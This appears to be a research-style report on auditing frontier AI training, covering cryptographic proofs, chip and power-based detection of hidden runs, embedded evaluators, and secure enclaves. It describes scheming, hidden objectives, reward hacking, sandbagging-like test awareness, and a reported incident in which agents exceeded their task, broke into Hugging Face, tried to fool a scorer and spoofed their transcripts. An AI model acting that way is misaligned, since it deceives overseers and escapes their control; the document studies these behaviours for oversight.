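A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation came out as claimed without revealing the private numbers in it. The developer commits to its weights and data, writes the calculation as a very large set of equations, and constructs a proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The auditor checks the proof using random challenges, which a false claim would have a negligible chance of passing. In principle this is ideal for an auditor, who doesn't need the weights or a large computer and doesn't have to trust the chip maker, as they would with a secure enclave.

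The difficulty is constructing the proof, which takes a lot of computation and memory. Training is much harder to prove than ordinary use of a model, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), because it runs for a long time, builds each step on the last, and often involves randomness. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are fast because they use short, imprecise numbers, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters, these values took up 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fitted on one chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

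Progress has still been fast. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, produced proofs for fine-tuning steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a model's loss and list the costs of earlier systems. The rows below come from different hardware, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Year | Model | What the proof covers | Time to construct it |
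|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Simple statistical model, about 1,000 parameters | Training | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| 2024 | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | One training update | 15 minutes |
| 2025 | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One update to a small set of added weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| 2026 | Language models, 1.1 to 13 billion parameters | Loss on one passage of 512 tokens | 41 seconds to about 2 minutes |

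Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each fine-tuning step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, but a laptop checked the final proof for a whole run in less than a fifth of a second.

Xia and colleagues put the computation needed to prove a fine-tuning step at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the invented model's 100 days of training, the proof would occupy the same cluster for more than 270 years. Zero-knowledge proofs of frontier pretraining are therefore impractical unless the ratio falls enormously.

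Liang and colleagues avoid this work by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the text. The amount of work doesn't depend on how long training lasted. Committing to the weights took about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, so the invented model would need around 15 hours on one chip if that trend held. These timings are sums of separately measured components, and a complete system might be slower.

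An auditor could use this method to obtain a trustworthy loss for a secret model. It wouldn't confirm the 1.80 on the invented page unless the developer also shared its test text, but a loss on text the auditor chose might be more useful because it would allow comparisons between companies. The developer could also prove the model's score on a set of harmful requests. This score bears most directly on safety, but the proof would establish only that the score is real. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

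### Was there another run?

All these methods start from a run the developer has declared. Shavit points out that a developer could publish hashed transcripts of its large runs and still have trained models it didn't disclose. To rule that out, someone has to account for the chips that could have been used to train them.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a hash of the part of the model it holds in memory, at moments the developer can't predict. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer must produce a training transcript that explains every hash they find. The inspectors use an international directory of chip owners to find out which chips exist.

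An auditor could detect a large training run with few inspections. Take a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the invented model's total, spread over a year. At full speed it would occupy about 4,000 H100s, or 4% of the chips of a company that owned 100,000. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a given month. Inspecting one random chip then has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence of the run, and 60 such inspections over the year have a 90% chance. For a company with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents, the same 90% chance would take roughly 1,000 inspections a year. That is still manageable, and an auditor would learn far more from the inspections than from subtracting declared runs from total capacity.

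But inspectors can't use the scheme yet, because it needs special firmware and many chips already in use lack the security features to support it. In mid-2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that logging of this kind was one to five years away.

Auditors could also check what the rest of the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running a random sample of the prompts a company says it processed. If the answers match, the claim that those chips were serving users becomes more credible.

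*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a more indirect test, matching every publicly available model to a verified run. If they all match, a large unverified run is less likely, because companies usually train large models to release them. The inference is weaker for unreleased models, such as the three on Anthropic's loss curve.

### A rhythm in the power supply

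Large training runs produce a pattern in power use that an inspector could measure from outside the computers. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as lasting about a second, with power use dropping by around 30% during the exchange. The whole building's power use then rises and falls about once per second. Serving users doesn't produce such a steady rhythm, because the mix of requests changes constantly.

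The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the researchers built a detector that follows it over time, using a technique from sonar. They tested it on simulated five-minute recordings of a data centre that was either training a model or serving one. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. Concealment lowered the detection rate in each five-minute window, but it also made training more expensive.

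The detector needs only a meter that takes two readings a second, so it would suit inspectors who don't trust the operator's equipment. They would still have to combine results from many five-minute windows before accusing anyone, because a day contains 288 of them and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site.

The largest uncertainty is whether real data centres behave like the simulated ones. The researchers based the training part of their model on published measurements, but they devised the part that represents serving users themselves and haven't compared it with real recordings. The detector also picks up any regular rhythm, so large batches of automated requests, other software with a repeating cycle, and even a chip's own power management can look like training. Some honest training runs update much more slowly, such as DeepSeek-V3 at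 about 20 seconds per update, so inspectors would need to search for slower rhythms as well, which requires longer recordings.

More direct evidence supports measurements taken closer to the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a real Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models their classifier was not trained on. But their method requires a very fast probe on the chip itself, whereas Kimpson and colleagues' method requires one meter for a building.

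*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already report about themselves. Kimpson and colleagues quote its accuracy as 98.2%, but the operator controls the hardware that produces those readings.

Power readings are most useful at a site that has declared no training. A large developer may train models all year, so an inspector would expect to detect a training rhythm at its sites and would struggle to tell which run it came from or how large that run was. Reinforcement learning already combines training and use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

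### An auditor without these tools

The auditors that American developers are due to hire by the end of 2026 probably won't have chip logs, power meters or hashed checkpoints. They can still check the developer's figures against each other, for example by comparing reported compute with chip-hours, and then look for records that the developer didn't write.

Chip purchases are a good place to start. Data-centre operators buy most AI chips from a small number of manufacturers, and both buyer and seller have invoices for each sale. Developers that rent chips have bills from a cloud company. The invented run used about 106 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $210 million at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. A company would find it hard to keep that much spending out of its accounts, and financial auditors already know how to trace it.

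Energy records are a second independent source. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that when its share of server and cooling power is included. The invented run's 44,000 chips would therefore have used about 150,000 megawatt-hours in 100 days. If the site was billed for only 50,000 megawatt-hours over that period, the declared run could not have happened there as described. A bill for 400,000 megawatt-hours would be consistent with the declaration but would leave most of the electricity unexplained.

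Both kinds of record mainly show the most a company could have computed, so they are better suited to catching overstated figures. For many purposes, auditors need to catch understated ones, since a developer near a legal threshold has a motive to report too little compute. Bills can expose an understatement only if they separate the run from everything else on the site, and a company that rents a whole cluster by the year may have no such breakdown.

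An auditor can sometimes detect an understated figure by testing the finished model. If the model performs far better than others with the same declared compute, the auditor has a reason to ask why, though some developers, such as DeepSeek, are more efficient than others. Specific contradictions are stronger evidence. For example, a developer might say that its training data ended in March, but the model accurately describes events from June without internet access. Then either the date is wrong or the developer trained the model further and didn't disclose it. An outside auditor can usually test a model only after its release, and can never test one that stays inside the company.

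## What does access to the training run itself add?

The checks described so far can confirm a developer's figures, but establishing that a model is safe requires examining the model itself or the records of its training. Training-run forensics means reconstructing what happened in training from checkpoints, data, transcripts and the developer's decision logs. Few outsiders have had this access, so much of the evidence on its value comes from experiments in which researchers varied how much an auditor could see.

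### Four teams and a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective involved reward models, the neural networks that score a model's answers during training. The researchers taught the model that reward models make certain systematic errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. As a result, the model produced whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, including things the researchers had never rewarded.

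The teams knew nothing about the objective or the training. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model in ways meant to expose the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model questions through a programming interface (API), and did not find the objective.

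Four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The data would probably help, though, because they included the documents that taught the model about the errors.

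### How much access does an audit need?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared access with two other resources an auditor could ask for, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the neural network the auditor trains to carry out the audit). They simulated three audits and trained a detector for each combination of the three resources. With the least access, the detector received only the model's answers. More access added the model's confidence scores, then the activity of its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the layer nearest the output.

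In one audit, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different fairness gaps and tried to estimate each gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. For the larger detectors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, so seeing its hidden layers doesn't make up for testing too few people. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another. An auditor who tests 50 people from each group will typically be off by about 0.10, and one who tests 5,000 from each by about 0.01.

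Another audit looked for manipulated answers, where the auditor asks about one case and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different one. For example, the auditor might ask about an applicant the model rejects and receive the answer for a similar applicant it approves. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, and a perfect detector gives 1.

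Detectors given only the answers stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had. A yes or no looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. On average, adding the confidence score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details about the applicant that later layers have discarded.

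The last audit was closest to current safety concerns. The researchers took transcripts from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and trained detectors to recognise when a model was lying. These are the average AUROC figures for lies of the kind used to train the detector:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
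| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer improved detection slightly more than thirty times as many transcripts did, and further layers added almost nothing. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing on one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. So access to a model's internals helped a great deal with a problem the auditor had prepared for, but much less with an unfamiliar one.

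Neither experiment tested summary-only disclosure. Even the team with the least access in the auditing game could question the model, and the detectors with the least access in the other study could see its answers. Any conclusion about an auditor who has only summary statistics is therefore an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe for hidden objectives and manipulated answers, because someone who can query a model can calculate averages of its behaviour as well as read individual replies. It is less clear for fairness, because a fairness gap is itself an aggregate statistic. A developer could publish it, and the remaining problem would be to check that it was true.

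### Problems that training can bury

All of these auditors examined finished models. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks outsiders should also look at how a model changed during training. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why testing a model just before release isn't enough. Some of the worst harm could occur during internal use, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system, as on the model. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them.

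Apollo Research worries mainly about scheming AIs, which its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as AIs that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It has proposed that third parties carry out training-run assessments, which concentrate on the stages after pretraining. It argues that scheming may be easier to detect partway through training than at the end.

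Suppose a model acquires an unintended goal during RL and learns that hiding it earns more reward. At first, hiding the goal takes some reasoning, and the model probably writes part of it down. The model also has incomplete information about what its developers can see, so it sometimes misbehaves where they notice. Training then penalises those mistakes, which may remove the goal or may only make the model more careful.

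The written evidence may fade too. Developers often reward shorter reasoning, and a model that has used the same strategy thousands of times no longer needs to spell it out. Training a model to sound helpful and harmless can also change how it words its reasoning. A possible example comes from Apollo's tests, in which GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.6 may have recognised the tests so easily that it no longer had to work this out in words.

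Apollo's argument for access to the training run applies to problems that are hard to find in the finished model but easier to find earlier. For example, someone testing the finished model for a backdoor has to guess the trigger, whereas the training data may contain it. For behaviour that is easy to test for, Apollo accepts the objection that only the finished model can hurt anyone. If a checkpoint used slurs and the released model doesn't, the checkpoint hardly matters.

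Apollo's case depends on two predictions, that scheming will be detectable at some point in training and that it will be much harder to detect afterwards. Apollo puts the chance that both are true at roughly 50% or more and considers that enough to justify preparing. Nobody has yet found a fully fledged schemer outside an experiment, so it is uncertain what the signs would look like. If researchers learn to read a model's goals directly from its internal activity, auditors may need only the finished model.

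### Checkpoints, data and decisions

Apollo divides these assessments into three levels, according to what the assessor examines:

| Level | What the assessor sees | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | The behaviour of saved models from different points in training | When a problem appeared, and whether it later seemed to go away |
| Data inspection | Training examples, RL tasks, scoring rules and transcripts | Whether training rewarded the problem |
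| Process review | A record of what the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether the developer fixed a problem or only its symptoms |

The simplest checkpoint evaluation requires no direct access. The assessor sends the developer a set of tests, and the developer runs them on its checkpoints and returns the transcripts. An assessor who can query the checkpoints can also follow up on strange answers. Apollo thinks developers could start with the simple version immediately. The tests can run during training, so they needn't delay a release.

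Checkpoint evaluations show how a model behaves in the assessor's tests, but not whether it behaved that way in training. A model that games an artificial test may never have been rewarded for doing so, or it may have gamed its real training tasks and been rewarded each time. Data inspections can distinguish these cases. They can also show whether a problem came from one badly designed dataset, which the developer can remove, or from pressure across hundreds of RL tasks, which is much harder to fix.

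An assessor with access to the data may still miss a problem in them. Suppose the invented model's 50 trillion pretraining tokens come from 50 billion documents, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of them. A random sample of 10 million documents would have only about a 5% chance of including a poisoned one. The assessor would need some idea of what to search for, perhaps from a checkpoint that had started to behave oddly. Later training uses far less data, so it is easier to inspect.

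Process reviews address a problem that honest developers create by accident. When a test reveals bad behaviour, the developer changes the training and tests again. Each change may be sensible, but repeating this process optimises for passing the test. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of removing a problem, a 5% chance of only hiding it from the test, and an 85% chance of doing neither. After one attempt, the chance that the problem is hidden is 5%. If the developer keeps trying until the model passes, that chance rises to one in three.

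The published test result would be the same whether the developer had removed the problem or hidden it. A decision log would at least show how many attempts there were and what each one changed. An assessor would particularly want to know whether the developer had responded to alarming written reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, since this can have much the same effect as Google's misplaced penalty. Nobody yet knows how much of this indirect pressure is too much. Apollo thinks researchers can't settle that until developers begin to share the records.

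### A growing preference for the grader

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a trend that a test of the finished model couldn't show. In joint work on reward-seeking, Apollo and OpenAI found that as RL progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what the user had asked for, or over what OpenAI's leadership had said it wanted.

This change would barely affect the average reward. Suppose the grader rewards what the user wants in 98% of training tasks. A model that switched completely from doing what the user wants to doing what the grader rewards would behave differently in only 2% of tasks, so its average reward would rise by at most two percentage points. The average would rise just as much if the model had become slightly better at its work. To tell which happened, researchers have to test the model at several checkpoints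 on tasks where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

A trend across checkpoints is also better evidence about the cause than a result from the finished model alone. A preference for graders in the finished model might have come from pretraining, human feedback or RL. If the preference grows during RL, RL is the most likely source. An assessor would still have to inspect the data to find out which RL tasks were responsible.

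### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of a real incident. It covers the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven agreed questions to answer. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis.

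The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to the test's designers, 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there whose names other agents could read. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

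Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right flag for any task. They didn't, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the supposed scorer worked.

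If the agents had submitted the flags, they would have got full marks, and a summary of the test would have shown a high score for hacking with no sign that they had cheated. The investigators could tell what happened because they had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning as well as the messages. The transcripts showed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

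The amount of data mattered as well as the kind. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and selected transcripts for it that showed signs of the intrusion. The investigators worked with about 285 of these on their first two visits. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. With the larger set, the investigators corrected some misunderstandings. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' plan, but it was the name of an agent.

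They also checked how complete their records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. This check required access to both the messages and the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, however, and the dataset captured a little over 90% of the activity itself.

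### What the logs couldn't settle

The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained clear examples. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they couldn't rule out that they had missed more skilful tampering. Hashing the transcripts would not have solved this, because the records were already false when the computer wrote them.

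The three investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts in six days because many ran to millions of tokens. They delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could. These agents made mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

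Other gaps came from the terms of the investigation:

| Subject | What the investigators established | What remained unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 95% of the attackers were an unreleased research model | How OpenAI had trained and used that model, part of which it redacted |
| Motive | The agents wanted to cheat the scorer | How training had produced agents willing to do this |
| Extent | What happened on the main board up to 13 July | Similar message boards in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
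| Severity | The agents knew the attack was out of scope | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances |
| Response | Outside the agreed questions | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate |

The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out some useful experiments. With access, the investigators could have given the model a solvable task in the same environment to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

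OpenAI also reviewed their report and could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

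According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, access to complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers. Such a search could show how often similar behaviour had occurred in training. METR would also like the developer to experiment with removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had most of the relevant transcripts and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they had neither the main model nor the training data.

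OpenAI didn't have to invite anyone. Goyal and colleagues note that SB 53 defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that the breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting in California. The state's yearly total of such incidents could therefore omit this one.

### Evaluators inside the company

An investigation after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and in September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies proposed a more permanent arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. These embedded evaluators work inside the developer and use its internal systems, but remain independent of it.

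The phrase "employee-like access" is vague, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues tried to make such terms more precise in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines four AI Assurance Levels. These range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the paper as the founding framework of AVERI, an AI auditing institute led by Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI.

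An audit's level indicates how much confidence the audit can justify. Without one, a company could truthfully call either a week's work or a year's work "an independent audit". Under the framework, credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information, so a review of the invented disclosure page would presumably not reach even the lowest level.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and points out that OpenAI did this voluntarily. He also says the arrangement falls short of the embedded evaluators with employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilots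 as much more restrictive than the promise.

Some of the projects are narrow by design. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. This could be very useful to readers of summary figures, because if OpenAI publishes a low rate of deception, they will have an independent opinion on whether the test behind it was any good.

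In a more ambitious project, six Apollo Research staff are to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them or their successors under control. The investigation covers whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone would notice the relevant reasoning. The agreement allows Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", and this right became important within three weeks.

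### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) contrasts this with the access OpenAI had listed in November, which included selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, and the company's monitoring systems.

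OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision in public while they were still talking. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to widen the access later, and a company could reasonably want to start with a small trial. The November list was also limited to "selected" models and "relevant" data, so OpenAI can argue that it never offered everything.

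According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that the pilot's terms didn't meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The safety group Nightingale later sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access on offer was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Transluce said that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

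Outsiders can't tell who is right about what was agreed, because the detailed terms and the negotiations are private. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale's conclusion seems to follow. Records from one part of training can't show whether a model misbehaved during internal use, and an auditor could learn little from them about the rest of training. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that training has taught a model to subvert its developers, and that the cause is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. A perfect inspection of one part that found nothing would lower the chance only to about 4.5%. Inspections of all ten that found nothing would lower it to 2.6%, even if they had only a 50% chance of catching the problem.

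The result matters beyond OpenAI. Faisal reports that the company has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and that hosting groups such as Apollo can keep the industry safe. This argument is much weaker if the developer can decide, after the announcement, how much its assessors see.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for caution. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and the privacy of people whose information is in the data. They also point out that outsiders with ordinary API access have inferred details of a model's design, extracted text from its training data, and trained competing models on its answers. Weights and training records would reveal far more. Each additional person with access also gives spies and hackers another target.

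Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that fits in a few sentences, which is harder to protect. A competitor would need a huge number of reasoning transcripts to copy a model's abilities, so the developer can let assessors read them on its own computers and limit how much they take away. But an improvement to a training method might take only a minute to explain, and network restrictions can't stop an assessor from remembering it.

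Developers can limit what assessors learn without refusing access altogether. They could start with an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Goyal and colleagues suggest bargaining over resources, so an auditor who can't see a model's internals might accept many more transcripts instead. In their study of lies, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers were nearly as useful as 100 with one. This trade worked on average for a familiar kind of lie, but no number of answers could make up for missing access when the developer was manipulating those answers.

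Developers usually use non-disclosure agreements to protect secrets that fit in a few sentences. The assessor can then see the evidence but can't publish it, as happened with much of what METR learned in its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Outside readers have to rely on the assessor's summary, which is more trustworthy than the developer's own only if the assessor is free to say what it couldn't examine.

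## Can structured transparency and secure enclaves fill the gap?

Developers limit access largely because anyone who can read a transcript or a weights file can also copy it. Structured transparency is meant to avoid this problem by letting an auditor get the answer to an agreed question and learn nothing else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

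An auditor who uses this approach still receives only a summary, but the auditor chooses the question, and a computer works out the answer from the real model or data in a way the auditor can check. In the invented disclosure, by contrast, the developer chose all thirteen lines, and the auditor had to take them on trust.

### Five parts of an information flow

The 2020 paper starts from three obstacles. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that people often can't share one fact without sharing others. For example, someone who shows a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals their name and photograph. An overseer who sees everything and reports only the answer would solve both problems, but somebody then has to watch the overseer, which is the recursive oversight problem. A developer faces this problem with an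 embedded evaluator, who learns the developer's secrets to report on its safety.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) also describes the edit problem, in which whoever stores information can change it before passing it on. A company could therefore alter a model after an audit and still present it as the audited one.

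Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts and illustrate them with a letter:

| Part | For a letter | For an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the text from the postal service | The auditor can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the test questions |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out anything that would give away a secret | The auditor can't work backwards from the result to the weights or to a single transcript |
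| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote it | The auditor can check which model and data the test used |
| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it | The auditor can check that the agreed test ran |
| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Nobody can change the test or release its result without the agreed approvals |

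A page of summary figures gives the developer a lot of privacy but gives the auditor neither kind of verification. An auditor with a copy of the weights can verify almost anything about the model, but the developer loses control of its most valuable asset.

### How an enclave audit works

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents its operator can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it protects data. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone at the cloud company who removed the memory and read it would find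 only scrambled data.

The signing key allows attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting hashes. The auditor supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can reuse an old report. The auditor then compares the hashes with the expected ones.

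A matching hash is useful only if the auditor knows what the program does. Ideally, the software is open source and its build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file and hash. One honest volunteer who got a different hash could then expose a substituted program.

An audit could go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a question and on who will receive the answer.
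2. The developer provides a mock version of its model or data, with the right format but invented contents, and the auditor uses it to write and test the audit code.
3. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
4. Both sides check the attestation.
5. The developer sends in its encrypted model or data, and the auditor sends in its encrypted test questions and its code.
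6. Each side reviews the code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The sixth step is difficult if the code is a trade secret. Trask, Messing and their co-authors suggest letting each side black out sensitive passages, provided those passages use only basic operations from an approved list. For example, the auditor might learn that a hidden passage can multiply and add numbers but can't send anything over a network.

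### Counting reward hacks

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the invented model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The mean loss of 1.80 describes pretraining, so it doesn't help. The auditor instead asks how many training transcripts show the model passing a test by tampering with the test or its scoring.

The model generated more than 9 trillion tokens of attempts during that training, or about 940 million transcripts if the average transcript is 10,000 tokens long. The auditor brings a written description of reward hacking and a classifier, a language model with 10 billion parameters that compares each transcript with the description. Running the classifier on every transcript would take eight H100 chips almost two years at 40% utilisation, but running it on a random sample of a million would take about 17 hours.

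Suppose the enclave reports that 30,000 of the million transcripts match. The auditor has already tried the classifier on transcripts with known answers and found that it catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. If *h* is the share of attempts that are hacks, then:

0.80*h* + 0.01(1 − *h*) = 0.03

This gives *h* ≈ 2.5%, or about 24 million hacks in the whole run. Nearly 10,000 of the 30,000 matches were false alarms, so the raw count would have misled the auditor. Running the same program separately on each tenth of the training would show whether hacking became more common. A second program could count the hacks that the model never mentioned in its written reasoning, the figure that exposed the effect of Google's misplaced penalty.

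The one-line answer reveals no transcript, but it is much better evidence about reward hacking than anything on the invented page. The attestation proves that the agreed program ran on a particular file, but the developer could still have removed the worst transcripts from that file beforehand. A program that counted the file's tokens would detect a large deletion, since the total should be close to 9 trillion. To detect a small one, the auditor would need the developer to have published hashes of the transcripts during training.

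### Asking questions of private data

In the simplest systems, which use no enclave, a researcher sends code to the company, which approves it, runs it on its own computers and returns the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes free software called PySyft for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how outside researchers used it to study recommendations on the video site Dailymotion. They found, without seeing the underlying data, that the site's algorithm didn't disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The arrangement also spared both sides an extensive legal review.

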